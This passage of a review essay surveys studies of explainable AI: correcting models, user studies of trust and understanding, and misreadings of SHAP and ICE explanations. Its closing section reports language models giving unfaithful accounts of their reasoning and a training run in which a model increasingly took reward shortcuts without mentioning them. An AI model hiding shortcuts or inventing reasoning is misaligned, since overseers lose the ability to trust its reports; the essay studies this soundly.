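Adding altered copies works with any model. For neural networks, developers can instead penalise reliance on whatever the person marked. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, train a network to minimise

− Σₙ Σₖ cₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂hₙⱼ Σₖ cₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

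The first term penalises wrong answers. For case *n* and class *k*, yₙₖ is 1 if the class is correct and 0 otherwise, ŷₙₖ is the probability the network assigns to that class, and cₖ adjusts for classes of unequal size. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small.

The middle term contains the correction. Aₙⱼ is 1 if the person marked part *j* of the case as irrelevant and 0 if not, and hₙⱼ is the network's internal activation for that part. The term is large when a small change in a marked part would change the output a lot, and λ₁ sets the term's weight.

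A linear version of the loan model shows what λ₁ does. Without a penalty, the best fit to the four kinds of applicant gives a loan an effect of −5 points. If the first term is the squared error and someone marks the loan as irrelevant for all four, the effect becomes −5 / (1 + 4λ₁). With λ₁ = 1, it is −1, and a larger λ₁ brings it closer to zero but never to zero.

Developers can also forbid a pattern, or edit an additive model by hand, as Caruana and colleagues could with the asthma term. These methods may give different results even when they start from the same objection. Suppose the loan officer believes that a loan should never raise a score, and the training data contain one record for each of the four kinds of applicant, with the loan model's scores as the answers. The model can fit any four scores.

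| Applicant | Original score | Relabel the 70 as 60 | Mark the loan as irrelevant | Forbid loans from raising scores | Delete the joint job-and-loan term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job and loan | 70 | 60 | 65 | 65 | 62.5 |
| Job only | 60 | 60 | 65 | 65 | 67.5 |
| Loan only | 30 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 37.5 |
| Neither | 50 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 42.5 |

When a person marks the loan as irrelevant, the system adds a copy of each record with the loan reversed and the score unchanged. The data then contains scores of both 60 and 70 for applicants with a job, whether or not they have a loan, so the retrained model predicts the average.

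All four corrected models satisfy the officer. But her objection was only about people with jobs, and two of the correction methods also change the scores of people without jobs. She would have to understand how the correction works, as well as how the model works, to foresee this.

### Models that improve without a person

Schramowski and colleagues showed that such corrections can work very well. They trained a network on pictures of clothing with decoy pixels that indicated the correct label during training but not in the test. They also trained networks to recognise objects in photographs and to tell diseased sugar beet leaves from healthy ones.

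| Test | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing, with misleading decoys | 48% | 85% |
| Objects in photographs | 78% | 73% |
| Beet leaves, original background | 99% | 95% |
| Beet leaves, background replaced by an average colour | 50% | 82% |

The photograph network had recognised horses partly by a source tag in the corner of the picture. The leaf network had relied on the gel under the leaves, so it did no better than guessing without the original background.

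These figures measure the models' improvement, not people's understanding. In the clothing experiment, a program took the person's place and marked every irrelevant pixel correctly. Both papers on explanatory interactive learning also included a study with people, but those studies were meant to examine trust. People may trust a model more after watching its explanations improve, yet still be unable to predict what it will do.

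### Explanatory debugging

An earlier experiment, reported in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015), did test understanding. The paper sets out principles for a system that ordinary users can correct. The explanations should be sound, meaning they don't describe the model as simpler than it is, and complete without overwhelming people. Users should be able to make corrections directly in the explanation and undo them. The system should always act on a correction and show what changed, even if the change is small.

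Kulesza and colleagues built these principles into EluciDebug, a program that resembles an email inbox and sorts messages into hockey and baseball. Its classifier estimates how likely each word is to appear in messages on each topic:

Pr(word | topic) = (p + F) / (sum of p + F over all words).

*F* is the number of times the word appears in the topic's training messages, and *p* is a constant, usually 1, that prevents probabilities of zero. Users see a bar for each word in each topic and can drag it up to increase *p*. Suppose the classifier knows ten words, which appear 90 times in total in the hockey messages. A word that appears four times has a probability of 5/100, or 5 percent. If a user raises its *p* to 12, the probability becomes 16/111, or about 14 percent. The program adjusts *p* as new messages arrive so that the correction keeps its effect.

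The experiment involved 77 people with little or no programming experience. Forty used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version that had no explanations and only let them label messages. Everyone started with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones, and had 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as possible.

| Measure | EluciDebug | Labelling only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
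| Classifier's F1 score with a short list of words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Classifier's F1 score with all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of obvious words (out of 8) | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Understanding of subtle words (out of 8) | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Understanding of folder size (out of 8) | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Total understanding (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses messages on a topic or wrongly includes others. EluciDebug users built better classifiers than the other group when the classifiers used only a short list of words, and each of their actions improved the classifier about twice as much as the other group's did. When Kulesza and colleagues later rebuilt the classifiers with every word in the labelled messages, the other group's were better because that group had labelled almost four times as many messages. Correcting reasons was therefore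 most useful when labels were scarce. The short list also kept the explanation readable, so the more accurate classifiers, which used every word, would have been harder to explain in full.

To test understanding, Kulesza and colleagues gave people three messages about swimming and tennis and told them that the program had learned from these alone. People then predicted how it would classify 12 new messages and explained why. Only the explanations counted towards the score, so lucky guesses did not raise it. EluciDebug users scored 52 percent higher, although they had not worked with these topics. Deep understanding requires this ability to transfer knowledge to new topics.

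However, the EluciDebug group also had a chart of important words during this test. About three quarters of the group's lead came from questions about subtle words, which have no obvious link to a topic but appeared in the training messages. Some people may simply have read these words off the chart. EluciDebug also explained that the classifier favours topics with more messages in their folder, but most people in both groups got every question about this wrong.

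The comparison also can't show whether correcting the classifier taught people anything, because the other group had neither explanations nor a way to correct words. People may have learned just as much from the explanations alone. Those who understood more tended to build better classifiers, with a correlation of 0.28, but this could mean that understanding helped them make corrections, that making corrections helped them understand, or that more careful people did better at both.

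### What happens when people can respond

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, varied explanations and corrections independently. In each of two experiments, 180 people reviewed 20 emails about hockey or baseball. Half saw the three words that most influenced each of the model's predictions. Within each half, a third gave no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the labels, and a third named the words that should matter.

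The first experiment used a classifier that was right 76.5 percent of the time. Explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, while the chance to give feedback had the opposite effect. People therefore fared worst when they saw the model's poor reasons but couldn't respond. The second experiment used a classifier that was right 94.4 percent of the time, and neither explanations nor feedback clearly affected frustration. But people who had to name important words without seeing an explanation trusted the classifier less than people who neither gave feedback nor saw explanations.

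Giving feedback had no significant effect on how well people felt they understood either classifier. Explanations raised this rating for the better classifier, but the effect was barely significant. Smith-Renner and colleagues didn't test whether people could predict an unchanged classifier's answers to new emails, but they asked whether the weaker classifier would repeat a mistake. Of those who had given feedback, 82 percent expected it to get the email right the second time. So did 53 percent of those who had given none, even though the classifier had nothing new to learn from. One participant wrote that "these sorts of things just get better" with use.

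Smith-Renner and colleagues applied the feedback only after the experiment. Corrected labels raised the weaker classifier's accuracy to 83.6 percent, and named words raised it to 86.2 percent. Whether people had seen explanations made a difference of less than 0.2 points. People who knew the two sports apparently didn't need to know much about the classifier to improve it.

Correcting a system can also make it seem worse. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, asked 153 people to check 90 pictures in which a system had supposedly drawn a box around every face. Some people only said whether each picture was right. Others also deleted and drew boxes, and believed the system learned from this between rounds, but the researchers had prepared all the outputs in advance, with 18 errors in total.

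People who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even when its accuracy rose from 70 to 90 percent over the three rounds. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that these people remembered the errors better because they had worked to fix them. The effects were small, explaining roughly 5 percent of the variation in trust and 3.5 percent of the variation in the error in people's estimates of accuracy.

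In a follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) added new groups to part of the earlier data, for a total of 107 people. Their abstract states that feedback lowered trust, but this experiment found no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy. The only significant difference, a narrow one, was that people who corrected boxes had a less favorable view of how the system had changed. Believing that the system was learning from them made no significant difference.

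In two further experiments, 144 online workers and 94 students reviewed a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some also corrected its list of the five most relevant words. These corrections had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy. The evidence that correcting a model lowers trust therefore comes mainly from the 2020 face experiment.

A more consistent result was that people misjudged whether accuracy was changing, even though they checked every output. Accuracy stayed at 80 percent in every round of all three 2026 experiments, but people thought the face detector was getting worse and the text classifier was getting better, whether or not they made corrections. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that the difference arose because errors about faces are obvious, while the choice of relevant words is partly a matter of opinion. But the text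 classifier also gave explanations, and the experiments didn't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the task.

Participants in Smith-Renner's and Honeycutt's experiments never saw a correction take effect. This let the researchers study feedback without also changing the model's quality, but it removed what people were most likely to learn from. A real correction changes the model, and seeing the result could teach people how the model works, much as setting the pressure helped students understand the rocket.

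### Whether correction requires understanding or produces it

Bruckert and colleagues argued that physicians can't correct rules they don't understand. The email experiments suggest that how much people need to understand depends on the correction. People only have to recognise that an email is about hockey to relabel it. They need to know what a network relies on to notice that it identifies horses by a source tag, because its answers look correct. The loan officer would need to know how each of the four corrections to the loan model changes other applicants' scores to choose between them.

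The evidence that correcting a model deepens understanding is much weaker. Kulesza and colleagues' experiment is encouraging, but the explanations alone could account for its result. A better experiment would give two groups the same explanations, let only one group make corrections that take effect, and test both without any charts. Because different corrections produce different models, the test would have to cover either a new model, as Kulesza and colleagues' did, or the model each person ended up with.

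Correcting a model can make a user's knowledge of it out of date. A user who has learned that a loan adds 10 points for people with jobs must relearn the rule after retraining. If she marked the loan as irrelevant, she must also notice that applicants with neither a job nor a loan have lost 10 points. Showing each change would make this easier, which is a good reason to follow Kulesza and colleagues' principle even if the changes are small.

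### When the person's belief is wrong

The program that corrected the clothing classifier always marked the right pixels, but people make mistakes. Kulesza and colleagues included an undo button because earlier research had found that users' feedback can make predictions worse, and Smith-Renner and colleagues cite similar results.

Suppose the loan model's original scores match how often each kind of applicant repays. Then the officer is wrong to believe that a loan should never raise a score, and all four corrections make the model less accurate. She may not find out, because the new explanations will accurately show that loans no longer raise scores. They match her belief only because she changed the model. She could end up understanding the model better while becoming more confident in a false belief about borrowers.

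Testing the model on past cases doesn't always show whether a correction was right. Accuracy would fall after the officer's mistake, but it also fell when Schramowski and colleagues removed the network's reliance on the source tag and the gel. They showed that the leaf correction was useful by replacing the background, which raised accuracy from 50 to 82 percent. For the pneumonia model, the equivalent test would need records of patients with asthma who did not receive intensive care. A hospital can't ethically withhold that care to collect them, so the decision to remove the asthma rule must rest largely on what doctors already know.

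## Interviews and observation of how people read explanations

People who correct a model can be wrong about the world, as the loan officer may be about borrowers, or can misunderstand the model even when every explanation they have read is accurate. A test score can show that someone misunderstood a model, but rarely why, so researchers have asked people to think aloud, interviewed them and watched them work.

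### The illusion of explanatory depth

Many people think they know how a zipper works until they try to explain it. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. People learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

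People rated themselves higher before they wrote the explanations than afterwards. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Later studies also found the illusion in children and experts.

Rozenblit and Keil thought that people who can name the parts of a device often assume they know how the parts work together. People also find it hard to tell what a complete explanation would contain, whereas they know what it takes to name a country's capital. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* adds that people may confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to connect a phone to it, not to learn about radio waves. Similarly, a loan applicant who knows which features a model uses may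 feel she understands the model, even if she doesn't know how it combines them.

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports three studies in which explaining one thing lowered people's ratings of their knowledge of unrelated things. After trying to explain a zipper, for example, they reported knowing less about how snow forms. A lower rating may therefore mean that people have become more modest in general, without having found the particular gap in their knowledge.

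### From single decisions to the whole model

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether people have this illusion about AI models. Participants played private lenders on a loan website. A table showed 16 loan requests at a time, each with a model's estimate of the risk of default, and coloured each feature red or blue according to its SHAP value. Participants could load another 16 requests, or edit an invented request and see the new estimate. They had local explanations and a way to explore, but no explanation of the whole model.

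In the study, 107 people took part online and 40 others by video call with a moderator. They rated their understanding several times on a 7-point scale. A rating of 4 meant they thought they understood the relative importance of the features, and 7 meant they thought they also understood how the features interact.

| When people rated themselves | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | Not asked |
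| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After predicting the model's answers | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The online group felt more knowledgeable after exploring the explanations, but answered an average of only 2.66 of the eight test questions correctly. The moderated group averaged 2.85, and guessing would have averaged 1.86. After seeing their results, the online participants rated their knowledge lower than they had before seeing any explanations.

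Writing an explanation lowered the ratings significantly only in the moderated group, whose members spent 10.9 minutes on it, compared with 6.7 minutes in the online group. Chromik and colleagues infer that self-explanation corrects overconfidence only if people put enough effort into it.

The results are good evidence that people overrated their understanding, but not that SHAP caused them to. The online participants already rated themselves above the middle of the scale before they saw any SHAP values, and no group took the test without explanations. Doing poorly on any hard test might have lowered people's ratings just as much.

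Six members of the moderated group thought aloud, which helps explain what went wrong. One searched for rules that always apply. Another decided that a borrower's credit history had the same effect whatever the other features were, then loaded more requests and found a counterexample. Participants often copied an odd case into the editor and changed one feature at a time. All six realised that features interact, but they often misjudged how much.

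Some people remembered fragments, such as that self-employed borrowers in rural areas are high risk, but missed that another feature, such as gender, also mattered. Others assumed that a feature always has an effect in the same direction and judged the model illogical when it didn't. Someone studying the loan model who sees several applicants with steady jobs and loans could easily conclude that loans help everyone, and then mistake the score of 30 for an applicant with only a loan for an error.

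The participants also found it hard to decide whether to generalise from an unusual case. The model used five features with two possible values, one with three and one with four, which makes 384 possible combinations. A table of 16 requests can show at most about 4 percent of them. Some participants asked for groups of similar requests and for examples of how features interact, which would be closer to a global account.

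### Clear explanations and unsupported conclusions

People can also infer too much from a single explanation. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 200 people could tell what an explanation leaves out. Most of them knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw four kinds of explanation of models that predicted disease risk. For each kind, they judged two statements, one that the explanation settled and one that it didn't, as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The models were simple enough to read directly, so the explanations could be completely accurate.

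| Explanation | Correct when the explanation settled the statement | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Map of how two features change the prediction | 85% | About 24% |
| Chart of each feature's overall importance | 68% | About 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself, as a formula or decision tree | 50% | About 27% |

The approximate figures are estimates from the study's regression results. Guessing at random among the three answers would be right 33 percent of the time, so with three of the four explanations, people did worse than chance at recognising that they couldn't know the answer. Those who wrongly gave a definite answer also tended to be more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't know, and the difference was significant for the importance chart and the model itself.

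Xuan and colleagues conclude that the clearest explanations are the most likely to mislead people, but their evidence is mixed. The model itself was about as hard to understand as the counterfactual, yet the regression found no significant difference between the model and the two clearer explanations in how often people recognised the limits. A reader may also choose "cannot infer" because she doesn't understand the explanation, and this would count as a correct answer about its limits. A safer conclusion is that people who can read an explanation may still draw false conclusions from it.

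Some wrong answers may also have come from sensible beliefs about the world. One statement was that a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. The importance chart doesn't show the direction of these effects, so the correct answer was "cannot infer". But a reader who knows that heavier people more often have diabetes might answer "true", which could well be how the model behaves even though the chart doesn't show it.

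### Nine readers and their assumptions

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (September 2026) interviewed nine people to find out how such conclusions arise. All nine had applied for a credit card, and none had formal training in machine learning. The participants studied a neural network's decision about Alex, an applicant who had scored 31 in a request for a higher credit limit. The network used six features.

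The interviewees saw a SHAP chart, a counterfactual explanation and a set of ICE curves, one at a time. After each, they answered four questions using that explanation alone:

- Which three features affected Alex's score most?
- Did the current value of a given feature help or hurt the score?
- Would a higher value of that feature raise or lower the score?
- What could Alex change to score 50?

No single explanation was enough to answer all four questions. People generally answered correctly when the explanation contained the answer. When it didn't, they rarely said so, and instead inferred an answer from assumptions about how the explanation worked.

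| Explanation | Assumption | People who made it | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A feature's contribution shows what changing the feature would do | 4 | SHAP compares Alex with the average applicant |
| Counterfactual | The features in the smallest change matter most | 7 | The smallest change can omit a feature that lowered the score |
| ICE | The size or shape of a curve shows how much the feature mattered | 9 | The curve covers imagined values and doesn't divide up the credit for the real score |
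| ICE | Other applicants have similar curves | 9 | A different value of another feature can reverse the curve |

One interviewee reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so "their values were low and we need to increase them". This reasoning can fail. In one version of the loan example, SHAP gave an applicant's loan a negative contribution, even though the applicant would have lost 10 points by paying it off.

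Xuan and colleagues call these explanations "leaky", after a term from software development. A leaky abstraction hides details of a system that users can ignore until they need to do something that depends on those details. Similarly, people can read a SHAP chart without knowing about the average applicant, unless they use it to decide what to change.

The wording of the interview questions may have encouraged some of these answers, because asking which three features mattered most implies that the person can find out. But when people in the later experiment could answer "cannot tell from this explanation", most of those without extra help still chose something else.

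Adding up the effects shown in several ICE curves works only if the features don't interact. All nine people in the study did this to find out how Alex could score 50, and Xuan and colleagues also list it in their table of results as a supported use of ICE. In the loan model, the same method wrongly predicts 90 instead of 60.

Next, the interviewees saw all three explanations together on a dashboard. It contained everything they needed to answer the four questions, but they often picked a favourite explanation and kept using it for questions it couldn't answer. One had ranked the features from the ICE curves, found that the SHAP chart seemed to match this ranking, and took that as confirmation that the curves show importance. Another couldn't make sense of the SHAP chart and ignored it.

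Finally, the interviewees used a chatbot that resembled other conversational explainers. It gave them relevant explanations but didn't tell them why their original explanation couldn't answer their question, and their misunderstandings often persisted. After reading a SHAP explanation, one person still thought that the features in a counterfactual must be the important ones. Another was confused because the global ranking of features differed from the local one.

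The interviewees had already explained their answers aloud, and some may have been reluctant to change their minds, so these interviews don't show that dashboards and chatbots mislead people who use them from the start. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* raises a different concern about chatbots, that people may feel they already know whatever they could easily ask an AI.

### Telling people what an explanation cannot show

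*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) had already proposed combining explanations to prevent such misunderstandings. It noted that interaction gives people more information but does not guarantee that they understand it. Xuan and colleagues turned the idea into a chatbot called Explanation Navigator, which handles each question in four steps:

1. It identifies what the person wants to know.
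2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can provide the answer.
3. If not, it tells the person why.
4. It shows a suitable second explanation.

If a user looking at an ICE curve asks which feature matters most, the chatbot replies that the curve shows how the score changes when one feature varies and the others stay fixed, so it can't measure how much that feature contributed to the current score. The chatbot then displays a SHAP chart. A language model interprets the question and words the reply, using a prepared list of what each method can and can't show. Ordinary programs calculate the explanations. The design draws on research showing that people give up misconceptions more readily if they learn why a belief is wrong and what to believe instead.

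The follow-up experiment had 316 participants. Each saw either SHAP charts or ICE curves for two applicants. A third got only the explanation and a short note about its meaning. The rest also asked a chatbot at least five questions about each applicant. One version of the chatbot only stated the explanation's limits, and the other was the full Explanation Navigator.

Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without using the chatbot. The explanation on the screen was enough to answer four of the questions. For the other six, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

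| Help before the test | Answerable questions, SHAP | Unanswerable questions, SHAP | Unanswerable questions, ICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short note only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that stated the limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also gave a second explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Each increase in the last two columns was statistically significant. With SHAP, people also did better on the answerable questions, which suggests that the chatbots did not raise these scores just by making people more cautious. More cautious people would probably have answered "cannot tell" too often and done worse on those questions.

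The people with a chatbot took about 16 minutes and the others about 10, so extra time and practice may explain part of the gain. Time and practice can't easily explain the difference between the two chatbots, which people used for similar lengths of time. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the second explanation helped because people could contrast it with the first.

The experiment had no group whose chatbot gave a second explanation without stating the limits of the first. Xuan and colleagues left out this group because the approach had failed in the interviews, but nine interviews are too few to measure how well it works. The experiment therefore shows that a second explanation adds something to a statement of limits, but not how much the statement contributes when a second explanation is given.

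The test also measured how well people understood the explanations, not the model. Someone could learn that a SHAP chart doesn't show what to change without learning anything about how the network treats applicants. This knowledge is still useful, because it could stop an applicant from acting on her own misreading of the chart. Even with the full chatbot, people missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

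People who were told only what the SHAP chart couldn't show rated it as less detailed than did people who had the short note, although the charts were of the same kind. The second explanation removed this difference. A developer who relied on satisfaction ratings might therefore drop a warning that was helping people.

### Data scientists and their tools

Data scientists make similar mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then planted these problems in a dataset and model for predicting income. They watched 11 other data scientists examine the model. Six used an additive model with its curves, and five used SHAP explanations of a large collection of decision trees. Both tools provided local and global explanations, and participants could also run their own analyses.

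| Problem | People who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The age of some high earners had been replaced by the average, 38 | 4 |
| The same kind of employer appeared under three names | 1 |
| Two features contained the same information about education | 3 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary bands | 3 |
| The data came from 1994 and might be out of date | 10 |
| Twenty errors were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

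Kaur and colleagues counted any mention of confusion or suspicion as noticing a problem. They also gave a strong hint about the old data by asking whether the model would work well today. The 11 people together had 44 chances to notice the first four problems and did so 11 times. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

One participant saw that income appeared to peak at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran several tests on the data, found that they agreed with SHAP about age, and concluded that there was no problem. The interviewee who took agreement between SHAP and ICE as confirmation had made a similar mistake. Both used a second source to support a conclusion when they could have used it to look for a fault.

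These results limit what one can conclude from the pneumonia model. Its developers spotted the asthma rule because they could read the whole model, but other people can look at a global explanation and miss a plainly visible fault. Hohman, Head and colleagues built *Gamut*, an interactive display, to study how data scientists understand additive models. Kaur and colleagues cite it as evidence that interaction is important for understanding, but their own participants could explore freely and still missed most of the planted problems.

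Some people trusted the tools because they were popular. One participant said they didn't fully understand SHAP values but assumed the tool must be showing them for a reason. Two others became sceptical when the charts didn't provide the explanation they expected, and one of them eventually wondered whether SHAP was an interpretability tool at all.

A survey of 197 data scientists tested how closely people look at such charts. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they weren't significantly more likely to mention suspicions about it or significantly less willing to deploy it. About two thirds of all respondents considered the model ready for use. Some people who saw the rearranged charts made up explanations for why the charts made sense.

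The survey participants couldn't explore the data for themselves, and mistakes would have had no consequences for them. Data scientists may well be more careful with a model they are accountable for. Participants also read the additive model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts. This is a point in favour of readable models, but the two tools drew their charts differently, so the chart design may have contributed.

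Other studies of professionals had similar findings. Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Dennis Collaris and colleagues found that practitioners' expectations of local feature importance didn't always match the methods' assumptions. Chromik and colleagues describe an earlier evaluation by Collaris's team, in which users didn't question local explanations even when the researchers provoked them to.

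### What each group looks for

In the Explanation Navigator experiment, people asked an average of 11 to 12 questions, and 77.5 percent of these went beyond the explanation on the screen. People shown a SHAP chart most often wanted to know what the applicant should change, while those shown ICE curves most often asked which features mattered. The figures are approximate because a language model sorted the questions, and some people may have asked questions only to reach the required five. Still, the results suggest that people who have read a local explanation soon want another kind of explanation or a chance to explore.

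The lenders in Chromik and colleagues' study wanted instead to learn how the model worked in general. Much like the best performers in Mindlin and colleagues' study, who started with an overview, they looked for overall patterns first and then used the editor to investigate exceptions.

To check a model for faults, data scientists need to see the whole model and compare it with the data. Local explanations of errors are less useful for this, as most of Kaur and colleagues' participants recognised when they saw only 20 such explanations. Data scientists are also the group best able to correct a model, but a correction tool would not have helped these participants with the problems they failed to notice.

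Xuan and colleagues cite research suggesting that clinicians want both the reasons for a particular case and broader information about how the model behaves. Chromik and colleagues cite a 2019 study of medical practitioners by Carrie Cai and colleagues, which identified the introduction to a system as a key time for forming impressions of it. This fits Mueller and colleagues' view that people most want a general account of a system when they start using it. Paterakis and colleagues argue, rather than report from observation, that experts such as clinicians and road-safety managers also ask whether the data sources are reliable in all conditions. An explanation of the model alone could not answer that question.

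### Small samples and the experiments' mixed results

Nine interviews can show how a person reaches a wrong conclusion, but not how common the mistake is. Four of the nine interviewees misread SHAP contributions as advice about what to change. The interviewees had answered flyers on social media, but even if they had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 14 to 79 percent. A small sample can also miss a problem entirely. If one person in ten makes a mistake, there is a 39 percent chance that none of nine randomly chosen people will.

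The larger follow-up experiment makes up for some of this by confirming that people without help rarely recognise the limits of SHAP charts and ICE curves. It didn't record their reasoning, so the evidence about why they go wrong still comes mainly from the interviews.

That reasoning may help explain why the earlier experiments disagreed. People use an explanation well when it directly answers their question, but often badly when they have to work out what else it implies. The zebra scores bore directly on the predictions people had to make, and they helped. The Pacman overlays left people to work out which program played better, and they made no significant difference.

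The same reasoning could explain the overreliance that He and colleagues found. Some interviewees took agreement between charts as confirmation. If He and colleagues' participants similarly took several explanations that fitted the model's advice as evidence that the advice was right, they would have had more reason to give up their own correct answers. He and colleagues didn't record enough of their participants' reasoning to confirm this.

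People can generalise correctly from single cases, as Baer and colleagues' experiment with accurate overlays showed. Their participants had only one simple pattern to find and got feedback after every practice curve, whereas Chromik and colleagues' lenders faced interacting features and got no feedback until after the test. Researchers could find out which difference matters more by giving lenders the same table of SHAP values with feedback on practice predictions, for both a model with interactions and one without.

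## Evidence from large language models

Most of the models in these experiments took a few features and returned a score or a class. A large language model takes a text of any length and writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using billions of learned numbers to calculate each token. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes how some researchers observe such models' responses to different prompts, much as behavioural psychologists do, while others examine the models' internal workings with methods inspired by neuroscience. Both approaches offer versions of local explanation, global interpretability and interaction.

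### The model's own account of an answer

Many language models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A user can also ask for reasons afterwards. Both are local explanations. They need no special tools, and they work for open-ended answers, where there may be no single score to divide among features. But the model generates both, and nothing guarantees that they describe the calculation behind the answer.

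*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the written reasoning of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, did not match its internal steps. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the prompt mentioned that a person had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 (it is about 0.755), as if it had calculated it, but a trace of its internal steps showed that it had divided 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning consistently ended at the new one. When they replaced the cosine with the square root of 64, the model always found 8 and reached the right answer, whatever the prompt suggested.

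The example is artificial, and the researchers already suspected what they would find. But it shows that the same model can write an accurate account of an easy calculation and an invented account of a hard one, using equally confident prose in both cases.

Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of getting a good score without doing the task as intended. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent at the end (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). In a comparable run in which the reasoning was not visible, mentions of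 shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause. Anyone who judged the penalised model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving.

### Predicting other answers from self-explanations

An explanation that is sometimes unfaithful can still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested self-explanations by counterfactual simulation. They turned records from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, into questions with two possible answers. A model answered a question and explained its answer. Other language models, the predictors, then guessed how it would answer a question about a similar case, both with and without the explanation. The measure was

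normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if an explanation raises predictors' accuracy from 80 to 84 percent, the gain is 4 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 20 percent.

The gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent across the 18 models tested. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when the other model was more capable. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. A more cautious reading is that an explanation carries information about the model that wrote it. The same learned numbers produce the explanation and the next answer, so the two could agree even if the explanation misdescribes how the model reached its first answer.

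Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Both choices killed the men, which suggests that the principle did not decide the first answer.

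The models seem to have been poor at describing how they used the most relevant details, and most failures did not look like attempts to hide a bias. In the income questions, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the new case had a different level of education, but no more common when it differed in sex or race. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) builds a similar prediction test into training to make written reasoning more informative about a model's other answers.

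The predictors in these results were all language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) describes a similar test with 28 people. Participants saw a yes/no question and the answer that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, had given, then predicted the model's answer to a follow-up question. They did this first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

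| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Written freely by a language model (average of three sets) | 53% | 53% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain of 2 percentage points is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which may well be due to chance. Over the same two phases, people's average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 5-point scale. The explanations thus made people much more confident but at best slightly more accurate, as earlier experiments found with other kinds of explanation.

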